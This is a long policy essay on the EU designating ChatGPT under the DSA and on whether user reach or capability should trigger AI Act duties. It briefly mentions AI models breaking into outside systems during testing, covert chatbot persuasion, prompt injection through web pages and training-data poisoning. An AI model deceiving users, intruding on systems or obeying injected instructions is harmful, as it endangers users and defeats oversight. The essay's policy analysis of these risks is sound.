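In its press release, the European Commission classifies ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine because it is an AI system that responds to people's prompts, "including by searching the web". The full decision may contain more reasoning, but the Commission still listed it as "not yet available" on 6 November 2026.

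The search feature fits the DSA's definition of an online search engine well, since people can ask about any subject and ChatGPT can look for answers across the web. Some publishers block ChatGPT from their sites, but the definition requires a search of all websites only "in principle". *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) notes that even Google indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.

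OpenAI would also have found it hard to deny that it runs a search engine. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the company has treated ChatGPT in its transparency reports since 2024 as subject to the DSA's general duties for search engines.

Before the designation, Joan Barata, a visiting law professor at Católica University in Porto, objected that only some of ChatGPT's features are search in a strict sense. Barata told Jahangir that regulators should distinguish tools that help people search from tools that deliver "elaborated answers", even if those answers start from a search. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues instead that a service can be a search engine if it does a search engine's job, whether it returns links or a written answer.

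The second view is more convincing for answers that draw on a live search. The definition accepts results "in any format", which would mean little if a written summary did not count. Google and Bing now put such summaries above their links. Barata's objection is much stronger for the rest of ChatGPT, because a user who asks it to rewrite a cover letter, for example, is not searching for anything.

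Barata also doubted that ChatGPT fits any of the DSA's three categories of intermediary (transmission, temporary storage and hosting). But the same doubt would apply to Google Search, which has been under the extra duties since 2023, because the DSA calls search engines intermediary services without putting them in any of the three categories.

### Search engine, platform or both

Lorente and Gardhouse, of the think tank The Future Society, argued in February 2026 that ChatGPT should have the duties of both a search engine and an online platform. They rely mainly on custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying customers set up with their own instructions and files. Customers can publish these for any registered user to find and use. OpenAI therefore hosts customers' material and disseminates it to the public, as an online platform does.

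This argument seems right for custom GPTs. Ordinary conversations, however, are private by default. A user can share one through a link, but others cannot find it by browsing or searching, and Lorente and Gardhouse accept that sharing by link is not dissemination to the public. They add that OpenAI could create a public gallery of conversations with few changes, and that Meta has already let users of its chatbot publish theirs in a feed.

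Even if custom GPTs are an online platform, the DSA's threshold applies only to that platform's own users. Lorente and Gardhouse found no public figure for how many people in the EU use them. The Commission therefore had good evidence for designating the search engine but no public evidence for designating a platform. Lorente and Gardhouse propose that OpenAI cover the risks of its platform features in the search engine's risk assessment, which would make a second user count unnecessary.

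Their argument for treating ChatGPT as a search engine even when it does not search is weaker. They reason that a model trained on much of the internet stores knowledge in a way that resembles an index, and that people use both to find information. But the DSA's definition requires searches of websites, and a model that answers from its training does not search any. Recital 119 of the AI Act, which they cite in support, says a chatbot may be a search engine "to the extent" that it "performs searches of, in principle, all websites". That wording covers ChatGPT's search feature but not answers produced without it.

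The choice of label also affects liability. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the platform label would have given OpenAI the DSA's exemption from liability for content that users supply. The exemption would probably have protected OpenAI little, because OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's answers. It would mainly have covered what customers put into custom GPTs.

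### Whose use counts

Vermeulen and Lemoine call the 159.1 million search users in the designation "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU audience. Lorente and Gardhouse would count all ChatGPT users, because they all have access to search and the system determines when to use it.

The share of ChatGPT users who trigger a web search may be quite large. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 percent of prompts. If every prompt were equally likely to trigger a search, 95 percent of people who sent five prompts in a month would trigger at least one (1 − 0.54⁵). But some people use ChatGPT only to write or program and may never trigger a search, so the actual share is probably lower.

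Zalando could not tell which shoppers had seen its partners' products, but OpenAI can record who has used search, because its software has to start each one. It can therefore leave everyone else out of its user count. Doing so does not affect the designation, because the latest figure for search users alone is more than four times the threshold, but it could affect the yearly supervision fee.

A more important question is whether the extra duties cover conversations that involve no search. Stan reads the designation as covering ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but they do not conclude that it designates the chat function. They suggest the chat function could instead be one of the "related systems" whose risks a provider must assess, along with those of its service, under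 Article 34 of the DSA. The European Commission seems to be keeping this option open, since it said in its press release that it can now investigate the functions behind the service and, where applicable, "any related system".

The answer matters because some of the worst reported harms arose in conversation. Lorente and Gardhouse describe a *New York Times* investigation into how ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusions and encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication. A chatbot can do this without searching the web. The case for treating chat as a related system is fairly strong, because people use chat and search in the same window and often cannot predict whether their next question will trigger a search. But the argument concerns what OpenAI must assess, and the Commission has not yet had to defend it in court.

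### The models behind the service

As an AI system, ChatGPT must meet some AI Act rules of its own, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI. The systemic-risk duties concern the models that generate its answers, and the compute presumption does not depend on how many people use them.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, just after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. If Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute is right, the presumption of systemic risk covered GPT-5 from the start, regardless of how many people in Europe used ChatGPT. The DSA's extra duties for ChatGPT start 17 months after GPT-5's release.

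A service like ChatGPT can also switch between models. Suppose it sends difficult questions to a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and simple ones to a smaller model trained with 4 × 10^24. If four-fifths of questions are simple, most answers come from a model to which the presumption does not apply. This holds even if the small model gained much of its capability from training on the large one's outputs. The Commission could still designate the small model under Annex XIII, where its number of users would be relevant.

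Under the DSA, a person who used the search feature in a given month counts once, whichever model generated the answers. Under the AI Act, a new version number does not necessarily mean a new model, because the new version may come from the same pre-training run.

The two triggers respond to quite different events in the life of the product:

| Event | Effect under the DSA | Effect under the AI Act |
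|---|---|---|
| OpenAI puts a much more powerful new model behind ChatGPT | Still designated, but OpenAI may have to reassess the risks first | The presumption applies to the new model if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP |
| Search use stays below 45 million for a year | The Commission ends the designation | None |
| Another company builds a popular app on the same model | None for ChatGPT | The model's duties stay the same |
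| OpenAI opens a public gallery of conversations | ChatGPT may also become an online platform | None for the model |
| 50 million more people chat without searching | None on the search count | None on the presumption |

The last row is the most troubling because the number of people who only chat with ChatGPT, the use most people associate with it, has no automatic effect under either law. OpenAI does not count these people when it applies the DSA, and they do not affect the presumption under the AI Act.

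### Where the AI Act refers back to the DSA

Recitals 118 to 120 of the AI Act connect it to the DSA. Recital 118 concerns AI systems and models that a company embeds in a very large platform or search engine. The DSA's risk-management rules apply to them, and the company should be presumed to have fulfilled the corresponding duties under the AI Act unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Recital 119 contains the passage on chatbots that search the web. Recital 120 adds that labelling AI-generated content should help very large platforms and search engines deal with disinformation.

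Oddly, Recital 118 means that a large audience could lighten OpenAI's work under the AI Act by bringing ChatGPT under the DSA. This makes sense for election disinformation, since OpenAI would otherwise analyse much the same risk twice. It should help OpenAI much less with weapons development or loss of control, which fit the DSA's list of risks poorly. OpenAI's models also run in other companies' products, and a risk assessment of ChatGPT would not cover those. The presumption of compliance is only in a recital, so OpenAI could not safely rely on it to skip a duty in Article 55.

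The other link concerns who supervises AI systems. The EU's AI Omnibus rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act to give the AI Office exclusive supervision of two groups of systems. The first is systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions such as systems that police authorities provide. The second is systems that are or form part of a very large platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most other systems.

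ChatGPT belongs to the first group however many people use it, because OpenAI develops both the chatbot and its models. User numbers determine the supervisor only when a company builds on another company's model. If Zalando added a shopping assistant built on another company's model to its store, the AI Office would supervise the assistant because Zalando is a very large platform. If a retailer with 20 million users added an identical assistant, a national authority would supervise it. The Commission supervises the models themselves in every case.

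Designation still changes how the AI Office approaches ChatGPT. Under recital 32 of the Omnibus, the "first point of entry" for assessing such a system is the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, and the Commission's DSA team can ask for its opinion. When either considers a fine, it should take account of any final penalty the company has already received for the same conduct.

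The same recital lets the two teams use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the DSA team found evidence in an audit that one of OpenAI's models helped people plan cyberattacks, the AI Office would apparently need OpenAI's consent to use it, or would have to request the evidence again under its own powers. This protects companies' rights of defence but reduces the benefit of having one institution enforce both laws.

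The DSA also gives outsiders a way to examine the models, which the AI Act does not. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam, told Jahangir that researchers' right to data might extend to training data or model weights if they needed these to identify a systemic risk. That would be a very broad reading, and OpenAI would surely resist it. Narrower requests look more realistic. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA's data access rules to study whether Google's AI-written summaries draw readers away from news sites.

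### Grok, Gemini and Claude

Grok, the chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, came under the DSA's extra duties because it is built into the social network X. The Commission designated X in April 2023, and X now reports 115.1 million users. The Commission therefore did not need to count Grok's own users or decide whether Grok was a search engine. According to the European Commission's list, it opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems in January 2026. At the time, it was still working out how to classify ChatGPT.

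A Commission source told Stieffatre at the time that the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network. The official quoted in April 2023 had said much the same. A chatbot inside a very large platform can therefore come under the extra duties with its first user, while a separate one has to attract 45 million of its own. This difference is defensible, because a chatbot on X can reach X's whole audience at once and its answers can spread there as posts. But it also means that Grok's separate app, which people can use without X, does not obviously come under X's designation.

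The AI Act makes no such distinction. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is 50 times the threshold, so the presumption would apply to the model whether people used it through X, the separate app or another company's product.

Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were not on the Commission's list as separate services in November 2026. The list covers only designated services, so the size of their audiences can't be inferred from their absence. Google Search was on the list, so the AI-written summaries in its results come under the DSA in the same way as Grok does on X.

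The reasoning in the ChatGPT decision should extend to any chatbot that searches the whole web. Its provider would then have to publish the number of its EU search users every six months, as OpenAI does. A provider that does not regard its chatbot as a search engine has little reason to publish this number, and the Commission would probably have to settle whether the chatbot is one before it could demand the figure.

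## Does audience size track risk? Platforms and models compared

Leaving people who only chat with ChatGPT out of both triggers is a problem only if a model becomes more dangerous as its audience grows. The case for counting a platform's users but testing a model's capability is roughly this:

1. A platform's harms spread through exposure, so they grow with its audience.
2. A capable model can do grave harm with few users, or before its release.
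3. The number of users is therefore the right trigger for platforms, and capability is the right trigger for models.

Both premises are mostly true, but the conclusion does not quite follow, because models can also cause the kind of harm that grows with an audience.

### What a platform's audience measures

The harm a platform does depends on how many people use it, what share of them come across something harmful, and how badly it affects them. Of these, the DSA measures only the number of users, which limits how many people the platform can harm directly. A platform with 2 million users, for example, cannot directly mislead 20 million voters. A large user base is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a platform when a harm matters because it is widespread, like a false rumour on the eve of an election.

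Actual harm can be far below the ceiling. Booking.com is a very large platform, but few people would expect a hotel-booking site to spread election rumours as a social network does. The designated services also probably differ more in risk than in audience size. YouTube reports about nine times as many users as XNXX, but the share of users who encounter a particular harm could easily differ a hundredfold between services. The threshold can therefore identify services that deserve a risk assessment, but user counts are a poor guide to which of them are the most dangerous.

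A small service can do more harm than a large one and still fall below the DSA's user threshold. For example, a forum with 30,000 members that encouraged extreme dieting and put one member in 100 in hospital would harm 300 people. A travel site with 60 million users that seriously harmed one in 10 million of them would harm six people, but only the travel site would meet the threshold.

This is a real objection to using audience size as a measure of harm, but it is weaker against the DSA, which uses audience size to identify harm on the scale of a society. Stanescu reads the *Amazon* judgment as giving decisive weight to reach, scale and disproportionate impact on society. On that reading, the forum's harm is grave but not systemic. The extra duties might not help the forum's members much anyway, because those duties rely on a provider to assess and reduce its own risks, and this provider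 wants people to diet dangerously. National regulators and the police seem better placed to deal with the forum.

The objection is stronger for a small service that is careless rather than malicious, since a risk assessment could improve the service. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold, but the DSA gives it no such power over a platform with too few users.

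### Grave harm without an audience

A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in hospital software can do so for its first customer, and may do so without any customer. In 2026, AI models broke into real outside systems while companies were testing them. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were and where they affected the EU.

A user count would also come too late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the request of the state's governor, points out that nobody can determine a model's impact on society until people use it. A legal duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release cannot depend on how many people use it afterwards.

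### More users, more misusers

Reach still matters for misuse, because a larger audience contains more people who want to do harm. Let *n* be the number of users, *m* the share who are malicious and *s* the chance that a malicious user succeeds. If users act independently, the chance of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − m × s)^n

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that one user in a million is malicious:

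| Users | Chance that a malicious user succeeds | Expected malicious users | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 100 million | 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 100% | 1 | 63% |

With a success rate of 1 percent, going from 100,000 users to 100 million turns a remote danger into a likely one, with a probability of 63 percent. A model that guarantees success reaches the same probability with one million users. In this calculation, multiplying the audience by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the success rate by 100, so the result does not support looking at capability alone.

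But the calculation also shows why capability should come first. If a model gives attackers no useful help, *s* is zero and no audience is large enough to produce a success. A single release can raise *s* from almost nothing to a serious level, while the EU's population limits how far *n* can grow there.

The assumption that every model has the same share of malicious users is also doubtful, since attackers can choose their tools. A model with a small audience can still pose a serious risk if that audience includes the people most determined to cause harm. If one person in a million is a potential attacker, the EU has about 450. Suppose that a tenth of them seek out the most capable model, which otherwise has only 100,000 users. The model then has 45 malicious users instead of the expected 0.1. If each has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from 0.1 percent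 to 36 percent.

A provider with few customers can reduce this danger by checking who they are. It could interview 2,000 engineers before giving them access, but not 100 million people. This protection depends on the provider choosing to check, so a provider that lets anyone sign up does not have it. Neither does the developer of an open-weight model, because it cannot control who downloads the model.

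The number of users matters more for lesser crimes such as fraud, where the harm depends on the total number of crimes. If one user in 10,000 tries to defraud somebody and a tenth of them succeed, 100 million users commit 1,000 frauds and 100,000 users commit one. A single successful attack on a power grid is a disaster, so the risk depends on the chance of at least one.

### Harm from ordinary use

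Röttger and colleagues are concerned with harms that arise when people use a model normally, whereas misuse requires a malicious user. Besides political slant, they mention a model that reinforces gender stereotypes when it helps people write stories, one that treats American customs as the default and gradually makes other cultures more alike, and one that misinforms people about climate change. They leave out the effects of AI in general, such as job losses, because the AI Act regulates individual models.

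They consider these harms less severe than the worst capability risks, since reach alone does not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they think the harms are "almost certainly materialising right now", which they infer from how many people already use these models rather than from measured effects on society. The inference seems safe for the biases themselves, but it is less clear how much those biases change what people believe.

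### Does a slanted chatbot change minds?

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) come close to testing this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

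Eight weeks of covert arguments moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation.

This is the best evidence against worrying about subtle political bias. If the three groups were about the same size, an effect of 0.034 would be hard to distinguish from zero. But if the estimate is right, a 1-point shift among 50 million users means half a million people, which could decide a close referendum.

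The experiment may also understate a biased model's effect on a whole society. Its chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. A model with a consistent political slant would push everyone the same way, so the effects would add up instead of partly cancelling out. The experiment covered a single policy, which probably came up rarely. A stereotype or cultural assumption could influence many more answers, over years rather than weeks.

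Chatbots that openly try to persuade are much more effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. On British policy issues, the models shifted people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

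If the effect of one conversation fades this much, a chatbot's long-term influence probably depends on how often people talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more for mass influence. For this kind of harm, that is a reason to base designation on user numbers.

Their results also suggest that a model does not need the most advanced capabilities to persuade people. The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can deliver, and an older model can also write long messages quickly. Without restrictions, the models made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers made them write messages as short and slow as a person's, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

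Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This supports the concern about misinformation, because users are unlikely to correct a model's errors themselves.

People may also resist a chatbot less than they resist another person. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), an AI model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince it. The questions were fairly trivial, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so people may defend their political views harder.

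Other research describes how such effects might build up but does not measure them across a society. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda, argues that small nudges, such as which facts a chatbot selects, can add up to significant influence. *Tailored to you* (2026) follows users of personalised chatbots over time and measures how close they feel to the chatbot and whether they rely on it too much. Such a study can show whether a feature makes individuals more dependent, but not the effect on society when 50 million people use it.

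Sceptics point to the lack of visible effects outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, people should be able to see it working, but they cannot. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that influence may be harder to achieve in the real world than in experiments.

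This is a good argument against the idea that AI campaigns are already swinging elections. It is weaker against concerns about unintended bias, which would be much harder to see because, unlike a campaign, it has no start date or target. A bias in a popular model affects all its users for as long as they use it, and researchers may struggle to find similar people who have not used the model.

On balance, the evidence supports Röttger and colleagues' view that these harms are real but milder than the worst capability risks. It justifies measuring them, but probably not giving every popular model the same duties as the most advanced ones.

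### When many products depend on one model

A popular model can also cause harm by failing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine an AI system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use. An attacker could hide instructions in web pages to trick the system into revealing private information, or plant malicious text in its training data to make it malfunction later. Products across the economy could then fail at about the same time. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with the systemic risk of large banks and argue that the damage could be dramatic even if the model has no catastrophic capabilities.

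This is a better argument for counting a model's users than the argument from bias, because the harm depends directly on how many products share the same flaw. If 10,000 companies build their products on the same model, a flaw in it affects all of them, whereas if they were spread evenly across 100 models, a flaw in one would affect about 100 companies.

What people do with a model matters as much as how many use it. *The California Report* cites employment, education and health care as areas where an AI system's decisions can change somebody's life. A model that helps 500 hospitals decide which patients to treat first could do more damage by failing than one that writes birthday poems for 20 million people. Röttger and colleagues recognise this kind of risk but exclude it from their measure of reach. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems address part of this risk by regulating individual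 uses, but they do not measure how many such systems would fail together.

### Would the extra duties help?

Even if a model's reach creates a risk, designating the model is useful only if the resulting duties reduce that risk. The AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models suit harms from reach unevenly:

- Evaluating a model can reveal political slant or stereotypes, because testers can ask it thousands of similar questions and compare the answers.
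- Reducing risks can include correcting those biases, though people will disagree about what a neutral answer looks like.
- Reporting serious incidents does little about gradual harm, which may never produce an incident, but is useful if a widely used model fails.
- Cybersecurity helps prevent attackers from tampering with a model, but does not make its answers less biased.

In practice, providers are likely to concentrate on dangerous capabilities. The draft code of practice that Röttger and colleagues examined singled out four types of systemic risk, which its drafters chose because they come from advanced capabilities. Risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination appeared in a secondary list for providers to consider. The draft also recognised discriminatory bias and large numbers of users as possible sources of risk, so a provider could have covered both, but providers had little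 reason to put them first. The final code may treat these risks differently.

The DSA's extra duties seem better suited to gradual harms. An independent auditor can check whether a company looked for bias, and outside researchers can use the company's data to study what people see over time. The CMPF notes that the AI Act's duties fall on developers and remain "largely detached from the downstream effects of content dissemination". The DSA explicitly requires the largest services to assess their effects on media pluralism and civic discourse. However, it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot is a search engine or an online platform, or part of one.

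### Four invented models

The four models below cover each combination of high or low capability and high or low reach. The two high-capability models match the best in the world, and the other two are about as capable as GPT-4 was in 2023.

| Invented model | Training compute | Users in the EU | AI Act | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship: high capability, high reach | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 60 million, through a chatbot that searches the web | Systemic-risk model, by presumption | The chatbot qualifies for designation as a search engine |
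| Specialist: high capability, low reach | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 2,000 engineers | Systemic-risk model, by presumption | No extra duties |
| Companion: low capability, high reach | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 60 million, through a companion app with private chats and no web search | No presumption; designation for reach alone is legally doubtful | No extra duties |
| Hobbyist: low capability, low reach | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,000 amateur programmers | No extra duties | No extra duties |

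The laws handle Flagship, Specialist and Hobbyist sensibly. Specialist best shows why a user count would be a bad trigger for models, since the 2,000 engineers who use it could include someone who wants to attack a power grid. But if its developer had trained it with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the presumption would not apply, and the Commission itself would probably have to find and designate the model.

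Companion is the difficult case because sixty million people confide in it, but neither law's extra duties clearly apply. The DSA's duties could apply if the model were part of a very large social network, or if 45 million people used a web search in the app. Even then, the conversations could be the same, and so could the risk that people become too dependent on them.

The app would still have to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and the CMPF points out that the AI Act bans subliminal manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, however many people use a system. But nobody would have to assess the app's combined effect on 60 million people.

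Failing to designate Specialist would probably be the worse mistake, because a single misuse of it could be catastrophic. If the EU can have only one trigger for models, capability is the better choice. But the EU already uses several criteria, so it could add a trigger for popular models.

### A combined trigger

A single test could combine capability and reach. Requiring both would wrongly exclude Specialist. Accepting either would bring in Companion, but it would also make Companion's developer protect the model's weights as carefully as if they were dangerous, even though many companies could build an equally capable model.

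A sliding scale would fit the misuse calculation better. The most advanced models would keep the extra duties regardless of reach, and a somewhat less capable model would get the same duties once it had enough users. For example, the law could cover any model within 10 points of the leader on Epoch AI's capability scale if at least 20 million people in the EU use it. GPT-6 Astra leads at 166, so this would include a model at 158 with that many users but not Companion, at about 126. The Commission could try something similar without a new law by combining the criteria in Annex XIII.

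The disadvantage of a sliding scale is that a model's status could change with its popularity. A provider might release a model with no extra duties and reach 20 million users a few months later, when it would be too late to evaluate the model before release. A sliding scale therefore works best for duties that a provider can meet while people are using the model, such as monitoring misuse and fixing flaws.

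### A separate tier for reach

The EU could instead create a separate tier for widely used AI products, with duties that suit the risks of wide use. The Spanish presidency proposed something like this in October 2023. A modern version could require tests for bias and dependence, data access for outside researchers, and plans for failures that affect many customers at once. Companion would be in this tier, Specialist would have only the capability duties, and Flagship would have both sets of duties.

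The tier should probably apply to products rather than models. Companies know how many people use their apps, and replacing the model behind an app would not reset the count. The law would also need to require model developers to warn other companies that build on their models about flaws.

Röttger and colleagues identify several drawbacks to giving reach a larger role. It would affect more companies and could distract the regulator from dangerous capabilities. The regulator would also need officials who understand bias and social effects as well as cyberattacks and weapons. Some governments would object to rules they see as political. This objection deserves particular attention because a regulator that tells companies which political answers are biased could itself distort public debate.

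A light version of the tier could avoid much of this by starting with requirements to publish user numbers and give researchers data, without dictating how chatbots should answer political questions. According to *The California Report*, AI developers averaged only 15 percent for transparency about downstream impact in a 2024 index, their lowest score in any area. The report suggests that companies hosting models could regularly report downloads, queries or users. If the data then showed substantial harm, legislators would have better grounds for stricter duties.

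A separate tier looks like the best fit for harms from ordinary use, as long as its duties stay light until the evidence improves. It would require new legislation, because the Commission can update the existing thresholds and criteria but cannot create a new class of products.

### Thresholds for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than the model. Their example of a trigger is annual spending of more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced, general AI. They expect such a threshold to spare start-ups and to need fewer changes than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

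A trigger based on the company would cover dangers that do not come from any single model. A spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage the systems that keep a developer's models under control. Two models could be more dangerous together than apart if one can act on its own and the other contains knowledge of biological weapons. The AI Act does not handle such risks well because its systemic-risk duties depend on classifying a particular model, and a model that a company uses only internally may never count as on the market.

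A company trigger is weak because small companies can build powerful models. *The California Report* cites DeepSeek as an example and advises against general measures of company size, such as headcount, which could also cover large firms that are only experimenting with AI. Spending on advanced AI is a better measure than headcount because it would exclude a supermarket chain with a few chatbots. But a spending trigger would still miss Specialist if its developer spent only $300 million a year, and Companion if the company behind the app had licensed an old model instead of developing its own.

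A spending threshold would therefore work better alongside the capability test than in place of it. The EU could use the threshold to add duties on security and internal use for the largest developers, and Article 51 would still cover capable models from smaller ones.
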